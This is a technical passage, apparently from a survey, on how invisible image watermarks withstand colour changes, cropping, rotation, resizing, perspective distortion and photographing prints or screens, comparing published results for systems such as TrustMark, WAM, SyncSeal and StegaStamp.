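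Gamma needs one more step because it isn't a uniform scaling. Scagliola compares each pixel value x with t, the geometric mean of the values marked before it, and works with u = ½ log(x / t). If an edit raises all values to the power γ and multiplies them by a, then

½ log(a · x^γ / (a · t^γ)) = γ · u

The factor a cancels, and the gamma curve becomes a scaling of u, which rational dither modulation can handle. The weak point is t, which noise shifts if it is computed from only a few pixels. None of these repairs can recover values that the edit clipped.

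### Luminance or colour

How much of a hidden signal survives greyscale conversion depends on which colour channels carry it. Adding 2 to all three values of a pixel raises its grey level by 2, but adding 2 to blue alone raises it by only 0.23, because blue has a weight of 0.114. In *AWPD* (2026), a study of watermark detection, one classical scheme writes the lowest bits of the blue channel and another shifts pairs of blue values by five levels, which leaves a change of about half a grey level after conversion. The study's classical schemes based on cosine and wavelet transforms use luminance instead. *Of-SemWat* (2025) also uses luminance, and hides text in medium-frequency patterns because changes to coarse patterns are too visible and editing often damages fine ones.

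Changing an image's saturation keeps each pixel's grey level, so it doesn't affect a luminance watermark unless values clip. It multiplies a watermark in the colour differences by the saturation factor, s. Greyscale conversion sets s to zero, which erases that watermark.

The effect of a hue shift depends on which colour values carry the watermark and how the program shifts the hue. Half a turn on the usual colour wheel replaces each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, x, with (largest + smallest − x), so 200, 150 and 100 become 100, 150 and 200. If the embedder had added 2 to all three values, each result would also be 2 higher, and the watermark would survive intact. Adding 2 only to green would give 100, 148 and 200, reversing the watermark. Adding 2 only to blue would raise the resulting red and green values by 2 instead. Some programs rotate the two colour axes of a format that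 stores luminance separately, which does not change a luminance watermark.

The drawback of luminance is that the eye notices errors in it more easily than errors in colour. However, *Luminark* (2026), which marks images during generation, found that luminance was also better for image quality. It compared luminance with single colour channels, the plain average of the three and a random mixture on three generative models. Every alternative gave a worse FID, a statistical measure of how far a set of generated pictures departs from real ones. The paper suggests that luminance works well because it accounts for most of the variation in natural images. The result may not carry over to finished photographs, because a model can adapt the rest of the picture to the watermark only during generation.

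### Brightness and saturation in tests

Mild brightness changes do little harm to most current systems. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, all 18 qualifying configurations survived brightness scaling by factors of 0.8 and 1.2. *ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested factors of 1.5, which clips pixel values above 170 to the maximum, and 2, which clips values of 128 or more. Despite this clipping, HiDDeN kept a bit accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 and Stable Signature 0.95 to 0.98 on 256 × 256 images with 48-bit payloads.

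The classical wavelet schemes did far worse in the same test. DWT-DCT scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and DWT-DCT-SVD between 0.45 and 0.50. Such errors would be expected from schemes that read coefficients against a fixed grid. But the severity of the edit can't fully explain why DWT-DCT-SVD passed one study and failed the other, because it also scored close to chance after JPEG compression at quality 80 in the tests by Ding and colleagues. The programs or picture sizes must differ between the studies in a way that affected the results.

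Increasing saturation can also make hidden data harder to recover. In *SpecGuard* (2025), a 40% increase lowered the share of bits recovered from 0.99 to 0.92. With a fixed decision threshold instead of the adaptive one, the share fell from 0.93 to 0.83. The adaptive threshold therefore helped mostly by improving recovery even without the edit, and only a little by reducing the loss the edit caused.

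### Capacity after colour edits

The September 2026 study by Gesny and Giboulot compares three existing systems with the authors' own, Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW). Its measure is the total of usable bits described earlier:

capacity = M′ × (1 − H(p))

M′ is the number of embedded bits, p is the share of those bits read incorrectly across all the test pictures, and H is the binary entropy.

SNW uses PixelSeal's network without its last layer. The earlier systems reduce the network's output to a shorter list of bits and leave part of it unused. SNW instead turns a codeword of 768 bits into a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, using a secret rotation as the key. The extractor estimates the direction, reverses the rotation and takes the sign of each coordinate as a bit. Training maximises the cosine between the intended and the recovered direction, which is a normalised correlation.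 If that cosine is ρ, the theory gives

bit accuracy = Φ(ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cosine of 0.91 gives an accuracy of about 98.6%, and 0.78 gives about 89%.

The table shows capacity in bits, measured on 1,000 photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with every watermark set to a PSNR of 48 decibels. The figure in brackets is the capacity per embedded bit.

| Edit | PixelSeal (256 bits) | Video Seal (256 bits) | TrustMark (100 bits) | SNW (768 bits) |
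|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240.5 (0.94) | 224.7 (0.88) | 61.1 (0.61) | 686.0 (0.89) |
| Brightness +0.2 | 230.1 (0.90) | 203.1 (0.79) | 53.0 (0.53) | 666.3 (0.87) |
| Contrast ×2 | 181.6 (0.71) | 138.1 (0.54) | 30.9 (0.31) | 394.6 (0.51) |
| Hue 0.5 | 188.5 (0.74) | 166.8 (0.65) | 38.9 (0.39) | 542.6 (0.71) |
| Saturation 1.5 | 237.6 (0.93) | 219.5 (0.86) | 57.3 (0.57) | 674.5 (0.88) |

SNW has by far the highest capacity in every row, but doubling the contrast reduces its capacity by 42% and PixelSeal's by only 24%, so SNW goes from 2.9 times PixelSeal's capacity to 2.2 times. For SNW, the cosine in the formula falls from about 0.91 to 0.78, and around 80 of the 768 bits are wrong. SNW also had the highest LPIPS score of the four, 0.0047 against PixelSeal's 0.0034, so its watermark may be slightly easier to notice at the same PSNR.

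Changing the saturation barely affects the capacity of any of the four methods, while the hue shift, presumably 180°, reduces it by between 21% (SNW) and 36% (TrustMark). In principle, a watermark added equally to all three colour channels would survive that shift. The loss must therefore come either from a signal that differs between the channels or from extractors that work poorly on unfamiliar colours, but the figures don't show which.

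TrustMark's low starting capacity of 61 bits, which means that about 7.6% of its bits were wrong before any edit, calls for some caution. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a fainter watermark from TrustMark's P version, at 49.4 decibels, yet it kept 99% of its bits after JPEG compression. Gesny and Giboulot don't name the version they used. If it was designed for a stronger watermark, weakening the watermark to reach 48 decibels would have put it at a disadvantage.

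Results also vary between pictures, which the averages don't show. Doubling the contrast clips much of a bright sky but little of an evenly lit wall, so an operator who chose an error-correcting code based on the average would lose some payloads entirely.

### Different bits on different computers

Software can change colours slightly even when nobody edits the picture. Video files and most JPEGs store luminance and colour differences (YUV), which a program converts to red, green and blue before the extractor runs. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same 13 files on an x86 server and an Apple ARM laptop. Twelve were short video clips marked with Video Seal, and one was a still image marked with TrustMark.

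For two of the clips, the computers returned different payloads, with up to two of the 256 bits changed. The stored YUV frames were identical on both computers, but the converted frames differed, even though both computers ran the same version of the conversion library. To confirm the cause, the team saved the converted frames from each computer and decoded both sets on both computers. The extractors' raw outputs differed by at most 0.00003 when the converted frames were the same, but by up to 0.92 when the frames came from different computers, which flipped some bits.

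In the original comparison, both affected clips had a very strong watermark. At that setting, some outputs were already close to zero, which is the boundary between reading a bit as 0 and reading it as 1. The still image lost no bits. Two wrong bits make no difference to a test that needs 167 matches out of 256, but without error correction they would prevent an exact reading. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend a fully specified colour conversion that gives the same result on every machine, or an extractor that reads the YUV values directly.

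## Cropping, resizing, rotation and flipping

Unlike compression and colour changes, geometric edits move the watermark, so even a crop or rotation too slight for a viewer to notice can make an intact payload unreadable. Either the extractor must locate the moved watermark, or the scheme must store the payload in a form that doesn't depend on position.

### Missing pixels and misplaced pixels

Cropping removes part of the watermark and can shift the rest out of alignment with the extractor's grid of blocks. Suppose the reader in the harbour example cuts the top 40 rows of sky off the 512 × 512 picture, which holds 256 bits in blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. The crop removes the top row of 16 blocks, along with their 16 bits. The next 16 blocks lose a quarter of their pixels, and the rest stay whole. If the extractor corrected for the missing rows, only the 16 lost bits would be left to chance,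 and it would get about 97% of the payload right. If it starts reading at the new top edge instead, it gets about half the payload right, which is no better than guessing, although most of the watermark is still there.

Misplacement does so much damage because a noise pattern matches a copy of itself only when the two line up exactly. After the one-pixel shift described earlier, the harbour pattern's correlation with itself typically falls from 1 to about 0.03 above or below zero.

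Schemes that store bits in the coefficients of 8 × 8 blocks have a similar weakness. After trimming three columns from the left of a picture, every block the extractor reads contains five columns of one original block and three of the next. Trimming eight columns keeps the remaining blocks intact but moves each one a block to the left, so the extractor reads the wrong block for each bit.

Rotating the harbour picture by 1° around its centre moves the middle of each edge by about 4.5 pixels and the corners by 6.3. Only the area within 29 pixels of the centre, about 1% of the picture, stays within half a pixel of its old position. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Watermarking for Images* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier work on ordinary photographs in which a rotation of 3.5° or a 2% change of size lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the match between two pictures from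 30 decibels to 3.

A coarser pattern tolerates larger shifts. If each sign covered 8 × 8 pixels, a sideways shift of one pixel would leave seven of every eight columns under the right sign. But a 32 × 32 block would then hold only 16 signs, and the large shapes in the scene would cancel out less well when the extractor adds up the block.

Resizing a whole picture is less of a problem for most learned systems, apart from the loss of fine detail when it shrinks. TrustMark, for example, resizes every picture to 256 × 256 pixels before reading the watermark, which undoes the change of size. Lin and colleagues described the same method in older systems but did not count it as robustness to scaling, because the detector always works at one scale. The method fails if the picture has been cropped first, because the program stretches the remaining piece to the full 256 × 256, leaving the watermark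 too large and in the wrong place.

### Searching for the right position

The most direct way to recover the payload after one of these edits is to try every likely position, angle and size until it appears. This takes little computation for a flip, since there are only two versions to read, but more for the other edits, which have many possible values.

For the harbour picture, suppose the extractor allows for shifts of up to 40 pixels in each direction, rotations of up to 10° either way, and enlargement or reduction of up to 10%. To align the edges to within about half a pixel, it has to search in steps of one pixel, a quarter of a degree and 0.4%. That makes 6,561 shifts, 81 angles and 51 sizes, or about 27 million combinations. *TrustMark* (Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse, 2023) reports 25 milliseconds for one reading on a graphics card. At that speed, trying every combination would take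 nearly eight days.

Searching also raises the risk of a false match, because each attempt is another chance for an unmarked picture to match by accident. At the earlier limit of one false match in a million, 27 million attempts on a single unmarked picture could produce as many as 27 false matches. To keep the risk for the whole search at one in a million, the chance of a false match on each attempt must be no more than one in 27 trillion. A 256-bit payload can meet that limit if the detector requires 188 matching bits instead of 167, but a 32-bit payload can't, because random bits match all 32 once in 4.3 billion tries.

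Faster computation doesn't remove this second problem, because a simple correlation detector that uses a Fourier transform to test all shifts at once is still testing every shift. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) notes that older work carefully controlled the number of tests for this reason. Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, add that changes of perspective have too many degrees of freedom for exhaustive search to be practical.

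### Fourier magnitudes and log-polar maps

Another approach is to hide the watermark in properties of the picture that a shift or a rotation hardly changes. The Fourier transform provides some. It describes an N × N picture as a sum of waves:

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

Here f(x, y) is the pixel value at (x, y), and u and v are the numbers of times the wave repeats across and down the picture. Each F(u, v) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests.

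If an image shifts by a pixels across and b down, with pixels that leave one side wrapping around to the other, each Fourier coefficient F(u, v) is multiplied by e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/N). This factor has a magnitude of 1, so only the phases change. For example, a row of four pixels with values 5, 2, 1, 0 has Fourier magnitudes of 8, 4.5, 4 and 4.5. Shifting the row one place to the right gives 0, 5, 2, 1, which has the same magnitudes.

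A real crop doesn't wrap pixels around to the other end of the row. If a new pixel of value 7 enters the row on the left and the 0 drops out, the magnitudes become 15, 6.4, 3 and 6.4. In a picture 512 pixels wide, a shift of ten pixels replaces only 2% of the columns, so the magnitudes change much less, though a heavy crop still changes them a lot.

Rotation and scaling do affect the magnitudes, but in a regular way. Turning the picture turns the map of magnitudes by the same angle, and enlarging the picture shrinks the map. Lin and colleagues therefore replace u and v with an angle θ and the logarithm of the distance from the centre, ρ. If someone turns the picture by α and enlarges it s times, the magnitude M becomes

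M′(ρ, θ) = s² · M(ρ + ln s, θ − α)

On this log-polar map, rotating the image shifts the values sideways, and resizing it shifts them up or down and multiplies them by a constant. Schemes built on this idea are called Fourier–Mellin schemes, after the two transforms they use.

Detection then takes four steps:

1. The detector computes the log-polar map of the picture it receives.
2. For each angle, it adds up the logarithms of the magnitudes at all distances. Moving the map up or down hardly changes these totals, and the factor s² adds the same amount to each.
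3. It adds the total for each angle to the total for the angle 90° further on. The spectrum of a picture repeats after half a turn, so 90 numbers remain, one per degree.
4. It compares these numbers with the watermark, which is also a list of 90 numbers, at each of the 90 possible rotations. The measure is a correlation coefficient, which ignores constant amounts and factors.

This replaces the 27 million attempts with 90. To keep the overall risk of a false match at one in a million, each comparison can have a risk of at most one in 90 million.

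To embed the watermark, the program computes the same totals for the original picture, takes a weighted average of them and the watermark, and adjusts the Fourier magnitudes until the picture produces the averaged totals. It leaves the phases unchanged, so the scene stays in place. Many pictures share the same 90 totals, so the program can choose one that looks almost the same as the original.

The mathematics holds only approximately in practice. The points of the log-polar map fall between the points of the Fourier transform, and converting back is unstable, so Lin and colleagues approximate the conversion with repeated small corrections. The discrete Fourier transform also treats the picture as if it repeated endlessly in a grid. Rotating the picture turns the scene but not the grid, so the spectrum of the rotated picture differs slightly from the rotated spectrum of the original. Lin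 and colleagues reduce this error by surrounding the picture with black before they transform it.

The researchers measured false positives on 10,000 images and robustness on 2,000, and concluded that the watermark withstands rotation, scaling and shifts. They tested cropping and JPEG compression separately. To keep the tests fair, they gave the detector no information about the edit and didn't count rotating an image and then rotating it back by the same angle as a test.

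The trade-off is a small payload, because the detector reports only whether one particular watermark is present. Lin and colleagues say detectors for several bits are possible in principle. The method also doesn't cover changes of aspect ratio, which occur whenever a website crops a picture and squeezes it into a fixed frame.

An invariant pattern can also fail when the rest of the system isn't invariant. Tree-Ring's pattern consists of rings in the Fourier transform of the starting noise, and a circle looks the same at any angle. But when Fernandez and colleagues rotated the images by 30°, Tree-Ring detected none of them at a 1% false positive rate, though it had detected all of them before the rotation. Its detector has to recover the noise by running the generative model backwards, and doing this with a rotated image evidently doesn't produce a cleanly rotated copy of the noise.

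### Hidden reference patterns

A scheme can measure an edit and undo it. The embedder adds a second signal, called a template, which has a known shape and carries no payload. The extractor finds the template, calculates the edit by comparing the template's current position with its known original position, and reverses the edit before reading the payload. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) credits Pereira and colleagues with an early version of this approach, and criticises such traditional methods for being tailored to particular edits.

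The watermark can also serve as its own template if the embedder repeats it in tiles. The extractor compares the picture with shifted copies of itself and finds a strong match whenever the shift equals a whole number of tiles. If the tiles were originally 128 pixels wide and the matches now lie 115 pixels apart along lines tilted by 3°, someone has shrunk the picture to 90% and turned it by 3°. The matches form a square grid, which looks the same after a quarter turn or a flip, so the extractor still has to try those orientations. It must also find where a tile begins.

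A third method, normalisation, puts each picture into a standard position before embedding the data and again before reading it. This position can depend on geometric moments, which are averages that describe how brightness is distributed over the picture. Cropping out a bright sky changes those averages, so normalisation based on them works best when the whole picture is kept.

Lin and colleagues point out that a template makes the picture slightly worse because it adds a second signal. It also adds a second way for extraction to fail, since an extractor that misjudges the edit will misread the payload, however well the payload has survived.

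### StirMark's small bends

All these methods assume that one simple transformation describes the whole edit. StirMark, a test program that Fabien Petitcolas and Markus Kuhn released in 1997, breaks that assumption. It imitates the small errors of printing and rescanning a picture by stretching, shearing, shifting and turning it by tiny random amounts, and bending it slightly. Viewers hardly notice the changes, but early commercial products whose hidden data could survive JPEG compression failed the test.

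A bend has no single angle or offset for the extractor to find. If the middle of the harbour picture moves by two pixels and the displacement fades smoothly to zero at the edges, most of the pattern is out of place whichever shift the extractor tries. But the displacement varies by less than half a pixel within any 32-pixel block, so an extractor could search for the best position block by block. However, a single block gives far less evidence about its position than the whole picture does. Dugelay and Petitcolas wrote a paper on countermeasures to random distortions of this kind.

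Learned extractors can tolerate some irregular displacement without a search. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) tested watermarks that mark only one region of a picture. One of their edits deletes 10, 30 or 50 randomly chosen rows, and as many columns, from a 512 × 512-pixel picture. After the picture loses 50 rows and is stretched back to its original size, its middle is typically three or four pixels out of place, and other parts are off by varying amounts.

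MaskWM's 64-bit payload survived well. Yao and colleagues measure the evidence for a match by the probability that random bits would match the payload equally well. Their average score for MaskWM corresponded to a probability of about one in 10¹⁷ before the edit and one in 200 billion after it, which is still very strong evidence of a match.

### Training on crops and flips

Most learned systems handle geometric edits through training rather than with a template or an invariant transform. Their designers include these edits in training so that the networks learn a signal the extractor can still read after the edits. HiDDeN started this practice with crops.

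How well a system survives cropping depends on how the training program crops the pictures. Fernandez and colleagues criticise MBRS and CIN, a system from 2022, for "fake cropping", in which the program keeps one piece of the picture in its original place and blacks out the rest. This trains the networks to handle missing pixels but not shifted ones, because the remaining pixels never move. The low error rate that Jia and colleagues reported for MBRS after severe crops therefore shows only that it tolerates missing pixels. When Fernandez and colleagues actually cropped the pictures, both systems had a bit accuracy of 0.50.

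The effect of training is even clearer with flips. Bui and colleagues flipped half of TrustMark's training pictures at random. In Tang and Bharati's October 2026 tests, TrustMark recovered almost every bit after a horizontal flip, while VINE scored 0.465 and Robust-Wide 0.452. The results were similar after a crop followed by resizing, with TrustMark and WAM scoring 1.000, Robust-Wide 0.539 and VINE 0.504.

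Scores can fall slightly below 0.5 without a flip turning ones into zeros, because Tang and Bharati wrote the same payload into every picture (the word "Watermarked" in VINE's case). If an extractor has lost the signal and tends to return certain bits, those bits will match a fixed payload somewhat more or less than half the time.

### Why TrustMark passes one crop test and fails another

TrustMark did far worse in the open-licence benchmark of the same month, in which Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures around the centre. When the crop kept half the width and half the height, bit accuracy was 0.510 for TrustMark-Q at a strength of 1.2 and 0.503 for Video Seal, about what random guessing would give. The other versions of TrustMark did no better.

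Crop size probably explains the contradiction. Since TrustMark stretches every image to 256 × 256 pixels, a tighter crop leaves the watermark more enlarged and further out of place. The table shows how far a point at the middle of an edge moves.

| Share of each side kept | Share of area kept | Displacement at the edge, in pixels of 256 | TrustMark-Q in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 13 | over 90% of payloads exact |
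| 70% | 49% | 38 | bit accuracy about 0.60 |
| 50% | 25% | 64 | bit accuracy 0.51 |

The entry for the 90% crop follows from TrustMark-Q's average over all 14 edits, if the two tighter crops left no payload intact.

TrustMark's training edits fit this pattern. Besides the flips, Bui and colleagues used a crop to 244 of 256 pixels, which keeps 95% of each side, and a random resize with a scale between 0.8 and 1.0. In the software library they used, a resize with these settings usually cuts out a piece with 80 to 100% of the area and stretches it to full size. If so, the mildest crop in the benchmark is within TrustMark's training range, and the other two are far outside it.

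A perfect score in the study by Tang and Bharati would then mean that their crop was mild. This is an inference, because the main paper doesn't give the crop's size. Their edit also enlarges the picture after cropping, a step the benchmark doesn't describe. The enlargement should matter little to a system that resizes every picture itself, but it would matter to an extractor that reads pictures at their original size, because it would put every pixel out of place.

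A third measurement, from Fernandez and colleagues, gave TrustMark a score of 0.53 after an edit they label "Crop 0.5". The label could refer to half the area or half of each side, but either crop is more severe than any used to train TrustMark.

Tolerance of one kind of displacement doesn't carry over to another. TrustMark's networks seem to have learned to read stretched watermarks but not tilted ones. Turning a 256-pixel picture by 5° moves the middle of each edge by 11 pixels, slightly less than the 90% crop does. But TrustMark wasn't trained on rotations, and Kazempourradi and colleagues list a 5° rotation among the edits that put the watermark outside its decoding grid. Padding and skewing had the same effect.

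"Survives cropping" is therefore too vague a product description for the news agency. Trimming 40 rows of sky keeps 92% of the harbour picture, and TrustMark would probably survive that crop. But a social network that crops a wide photograph to a square preview can easily remove a third of it or more.

### Reading the payload at every pixel

For every pixel, the extractor in WAM (Watermark Anything Model) predicts whether a watermark is present and what the 32 payload bits are. Combining the predictions from the marked pixels gives the payload. Every part of the marked area carries the complete payload, so it can be read from any sufficiently large piece of that area.

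This addresses both problems that cropping causes. In the benchmark, WAM kept a bit accuracy of 0.964 when images were cropped to half their width and height, the highest among the systems that Kazempourradi and colleagues single out. PixelSeal at strength 0.15 came second with 0.826.

PixelSeal nevertheless kept more information. At those accuracies, the earlier formula gives at most 25 usable bits out of 32 for WAM and 85 out of 256 for PixelSeal. PixelSeal also matched 211 bits on average, well above the 167 needed to confirm an expected payload. WAM is allowed only two wrong bits in that test and averaged slightly more than one, so some pictures must have come close to the limit or failed. Without error correction, neither system could reliably give the agency a number it didn't already know after such a crop.

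Reading locally doesn't help with rotation. Fernandez and colleagues found that WAM read 99% of the bits after a flip and after their crop, but only 50% after a rotation of 30°. Each small patch of the rotated picture contains a tilted pattern that the extractor can't read, so combining the patches doesn't recover the payload.

### Learned realignment

Fernandez and colleagues' SyncSeal revives the template approach, using trained networks. One network adds a faint signal, which carries no payload, on top of an existing watermark. A second network uses that signal in the edited picture to estimate how the picture has moved.

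*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* uses an earlier version of the idea. It hides four short messages in a picture, one in each quarter, then searches for the lines that separate them and repeats the comparison with the arrangement flipped. This can detect flips, rotations of up to 20° and crops that keep the top left corner.

SyncSeal does without the search. Its extractor returns eight numbers, which are the positions in the original picture of the four corners of the picture it has received. Positions run from −1 to 1 in each direction. For the harbour picture without its top 40 rows, the correct answer is

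(−1, −0.84), (1, −0.84), (1, 1), (−1, 1)

starting at the top left and going clockwise. After a horizontal flip of the whole picture, it would be (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1). Four pairs of points fix a homography, the kind of transformation that covers shifts, crops, rotations, flips and changes of perspective. Software reverses it and passes the realigned picture to the ordinary extractor.

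During training, the program applies three random geometric edits to each picture, followed by two changes such as compression or altered brightness. The crops keep between 30 and 100% of the area, and rotations go up to 135° in either direction. The two networks minimise

Σ |estimated corner − true corner| − 0.1 × D(marked)

The sum adds up the errors in all eight numbers. D is a discriminator's score, as in PixelSeal's training.

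On test pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, the estimated corner positions were off by an average of 1.3 pixels after a 5° rotation, 3.3 after a flip and 7.2 after the "0.5" crop. A second edit sometimes made the estimate much worse. For example, halving the contrast as well raised the error after the 5° rotation to 27.6 pixels.

An error of several pixels would ruin the harbour pattern because its signs are only one pixel wide. Learned watermarks are usually coarser, so rough realignment can be enough. The table gives the bit accuracy of four systems before and after the team added SyncSeal.

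| System | No edit | Flip | 30° rotation | "0.5" crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.51 → 0.98 | 0.49 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.83 |
| MBRS | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| TrustMark | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.92 |
| WAM | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.97 |

Realignment improves accuracy most after rotation, since nearly all the pixels are still there and only need to be moved back. It can't restore pixels removed by a crop. With SyncSeal added, MBRS has the lowest accuracy of the four in every column. It still misreads a quarter of the bits after a flip, which removes no pixels, so it may need more precise alignment than SyncSeal provides. Tree-Ring's detection rate after a 30° rotation also rose from zero to 94%.

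SyncSeal is also fast, with an extractor that takes 12 milliseconds, against 565 for the older four-message method. In Fernandez and colleagues' own figures, the older method is more accurate on flips, with a corner error of 1.7 pixels against 3.3 for SyncSeal, although they write that SyncSeal beats it on every geometric edit. SyncSeal can't recover the original picture's size, because it first resizes everything to 256 × 256. A watermark that has to be read at its original size would need that information from elsewhere.

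### Independent tests of SyncSeal

Yao and colleagues tested SyncSeal on 800 pictures with five watermarking systems. The watermarks covered on average only 9 to 15% of each picture, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to watermarks that fill the frame, but comparing results with and without SyncSeal is still useful. For MaskWM, realignment made the evidence for a match billions of times stronger after shearing the picture or shifting it by 5 to 20 pixels, and several hundred million times stronger after rotating it.

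SyncSeal restored MaskWM's payload after a diagonal flip, which swaps rows and columns, but not after a vertical flip. This is likely because SyncSeal's training edits included horizontal flips and quarter turns, which combine to make a diagonal flip. A vertical flip is equivalent to a horizontal flip plus a half turn, and no single training rotation exceeded 135°.

PixelSeal did worse with SyncSeal than without it, even on unedited pictures. Yao and colleagues suggest that the second signal changes the marked picture in ways that PixelSeal's extractor isn't designed to handle. TrustMark also did slightly worse with SyncSeal after crops, whereas Fernandez and colleagues had measured a large gain. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues used TrustMark differently, marking a small rectangle and relying on a separate detector to find it before reading the mark.

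The extra signal also makes the watermark easier to see. SyncSeal alone has a PSNR of 43.9 decibels. PixelSeal at its default strength had 45.9 in the benchmark, and the two together would have about 41.8 if their signals are unrelated. In tests by Yao and colleagues, adding SyncSeal lowered the PSNR by 7 to 19 decibels. The drop was larger there because the watermark alone had changed so little of each picture.

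Realignment can also introduce errors into a picture that was never misaligned, as MBRS's drop from 0.98 to 0.95 shows. To avoid this, an extractor can read each picture twice, once as received and once after realignment, and accept either result. The second reading adds little computation compared with the 27 million readings of a full search, and it at most doubles the risk of a false match.

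## Perspective change and photographs of prints and screens

People seldom hold a camera exactly parallel to the picture they are photographing, so the near side comes out larger than the far side and a rectangle becomes a lopsided quadrilateral. The extractor has to recover the hidden data despite this distortion and the blur, noise and uneven light of the photograph.

### A mapping with eight parameters

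Let x and y run from −1 to 1 across and down the picture, as in SyncSeal's corner positions. A perspective change moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) / (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

Suppose the harbour picture is 30 cm wide on a screen, and a phone photographs it from 30 cm away, 30° to the left of centre. Then h₁ is cos 30°, or 0.866, and h₅ is 1. The picture's half-width divided by the distance, times sin 30°, gives h₇ = 0.25. The other five parameters are zero.

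The top right corner starts at (1, −1). Its denominator is 1.25, so it moves to (0.693, −0.8), which is 79 pixels inwards and 51 pixels down in a picture 512 pixels wide. The left edge grows by a third.

Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling together need only four parameters: two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the size. Affine maps have six because they also allow shearing and stretching in one direction. Their h₇ and h₈ are zero, so parallel lines stay parallel, whereas a perspective change can make them converge.

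Log-polar methods depend on the whole picture being rotated by one angle and scaled by one factor, so that the whole map of Fourier magnitudes shifts together. In the example, the vertical scale falls from 133% at the left edge to 80% at the right, and the horizontal scale falls from 154% to 55%. Each part of the picture would shift the map by a different amount, so no single correction fits.

### Printing and scanning

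A flatbed scanner keeps the page parallel to its sensor, so six parameters are usually enough to describe the distortion. Log-polar methods still have trouble, because printers and scanners often stretch a picture by several per cent in one direction. Larkin, Fletcher and Hardy (2013) report in *Tenacious tagging of images via Mellin monomials* that a 1% stretch lowers the correlation peak of a random noise pattern by 80% in a 512 × 512 picture. A drop of about this size is expected, because only the middle fifth of the picture stays within half a pixel of its old position. The peak of their own earlier pattern, which tolerated rotation and scaling, fell by 55%.

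Their solution is a template of four striped patterns. Across the stripes, each pattern varies roughly as

cos(σ log |x|)

where x is the distance from the pattern's centre line and σ sets how quickly the stripes repeat. Enlarging the pattern a times only subtracts the constant σ log a inside the cosine, so a suitable detector still recognises it. An affine map turns straight stripes into other straight stripes, which leaves only two unknowns for each pattern, its angle and its distance from the centre of the picture.

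The detector finds these striped patterns by adding up pixel values along lines in every direction. When the direction matches the stripes, the pattern collapses into a one-dimensional signal, and correlation turns that signal into a sharp peak. Four patterns give eight measurements, more than enough to determine the six parameters of an affine map. The payload is a separate spread-spectrum signal.

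Larkin and colleagues report that their marked images survive almost all of StirMark's tests. However, their design does not cover photographs taken at an angle, because perspective makes parallel stripes converge.

### Flattening the picture or training on warps

One way to correct perspective is to find the picture's outline in the photograph and flatten the picture before reading the hidden data. Each corner gives two equations, one for x′ and one for y′, so four corners fix all eight parameters, and software can reverse the mapping as it does with SyncSeal. A person checking a single doubtful copy can mark the corners by hand.

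This fails if the photograph shows only part of the picture, because the visible outline is then not the original one. An automatic detector also needs a feature it can locate in the photograph. *Learning Invisible Markers for Hidden Codes in Offline to Online Photography* (2022) argues that the visible markers earlier systems needed to locate their hidden codes defeat the purpose of hiding them. It trains a network to produce invisible markers instead.

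Designers can instead apply random perspective changes during training, so that the extractor learns to read a warped watermark without needing an outline. This works only within the range of warps used in training. The two approaches work well together because an extractor that tolerates small warps can make up for errors in the detected outline.

### StegaStamp

*StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2020) combined both approaches in a system that many later studies of photographed watermarks use for comparison. The system was meant to let a phone read a web link from an ordinary-looking photograph, in print or on a screen, as it would from a QR code.

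The embedder hides 100 bits in a picture of 400 × 400 pixels. During training, the program applies a whole chain of edits to each marked picture, whereas HiDDeN and MBRS use one kind of edit at a time:

- a perspective change that moves each corner by up to 10% of the picture's width or height
- motion blur and the blur of a badly focused lens
- random changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast
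- random noise
- an approximation of JPEG compression

A separate detector network first marks the areas of a photograph that seem to contain a watermark. Software then fits a quadrilateral around each area, works out the perspective change and flattens the area back to 400 × 400 pixels. The extractor has its own small alignment network for any remaining distortion. Warps of 10% are therefore enough in training, even though someone may photograph the picture with a phone at a much steeper angle.

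The payload holds a 56-bit message plus parity bits from an error-correcting code that can repair up to five errors. Fifty-six bits allow about 72 quadrillion different messages, enough to give every photograph on the internet its own.

Tancik and colleagues tested prints from three printers and pictures on three screens, photographing each with a webcam, a phone and an SLR camera. Average bit accuracy across the 18 combinations was 98.7%, and most reached 99%. Accuracy was lowest for the office printer, at 96 to 97% depending on the camera. At 96%, about four bits are wrong in each payload, and the error-correcting code can fix at most five. If errors were independent, roughly one reading in five would fail. In tests outside the laboratory, the detector was the weakest part of the system.

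The trade-off for surviving being photographed from a print or screen is a visible watermark. *StegaStamp* reports that the added pattern can show in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky. Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, measured a PSNR of 29.3 decibels for StegaStamp and 40.5 for TrustMark, so StegaStamp changes pixels about 3.6 times as much.

The simulated camera is also simpler than a real one. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) argues that a chain of image filters can't reproduce varied lighting and shadows. Its system trains on rendered three-dimensional scenes and, in the paper's tests, outperformed StegaStamp in many physical settings.

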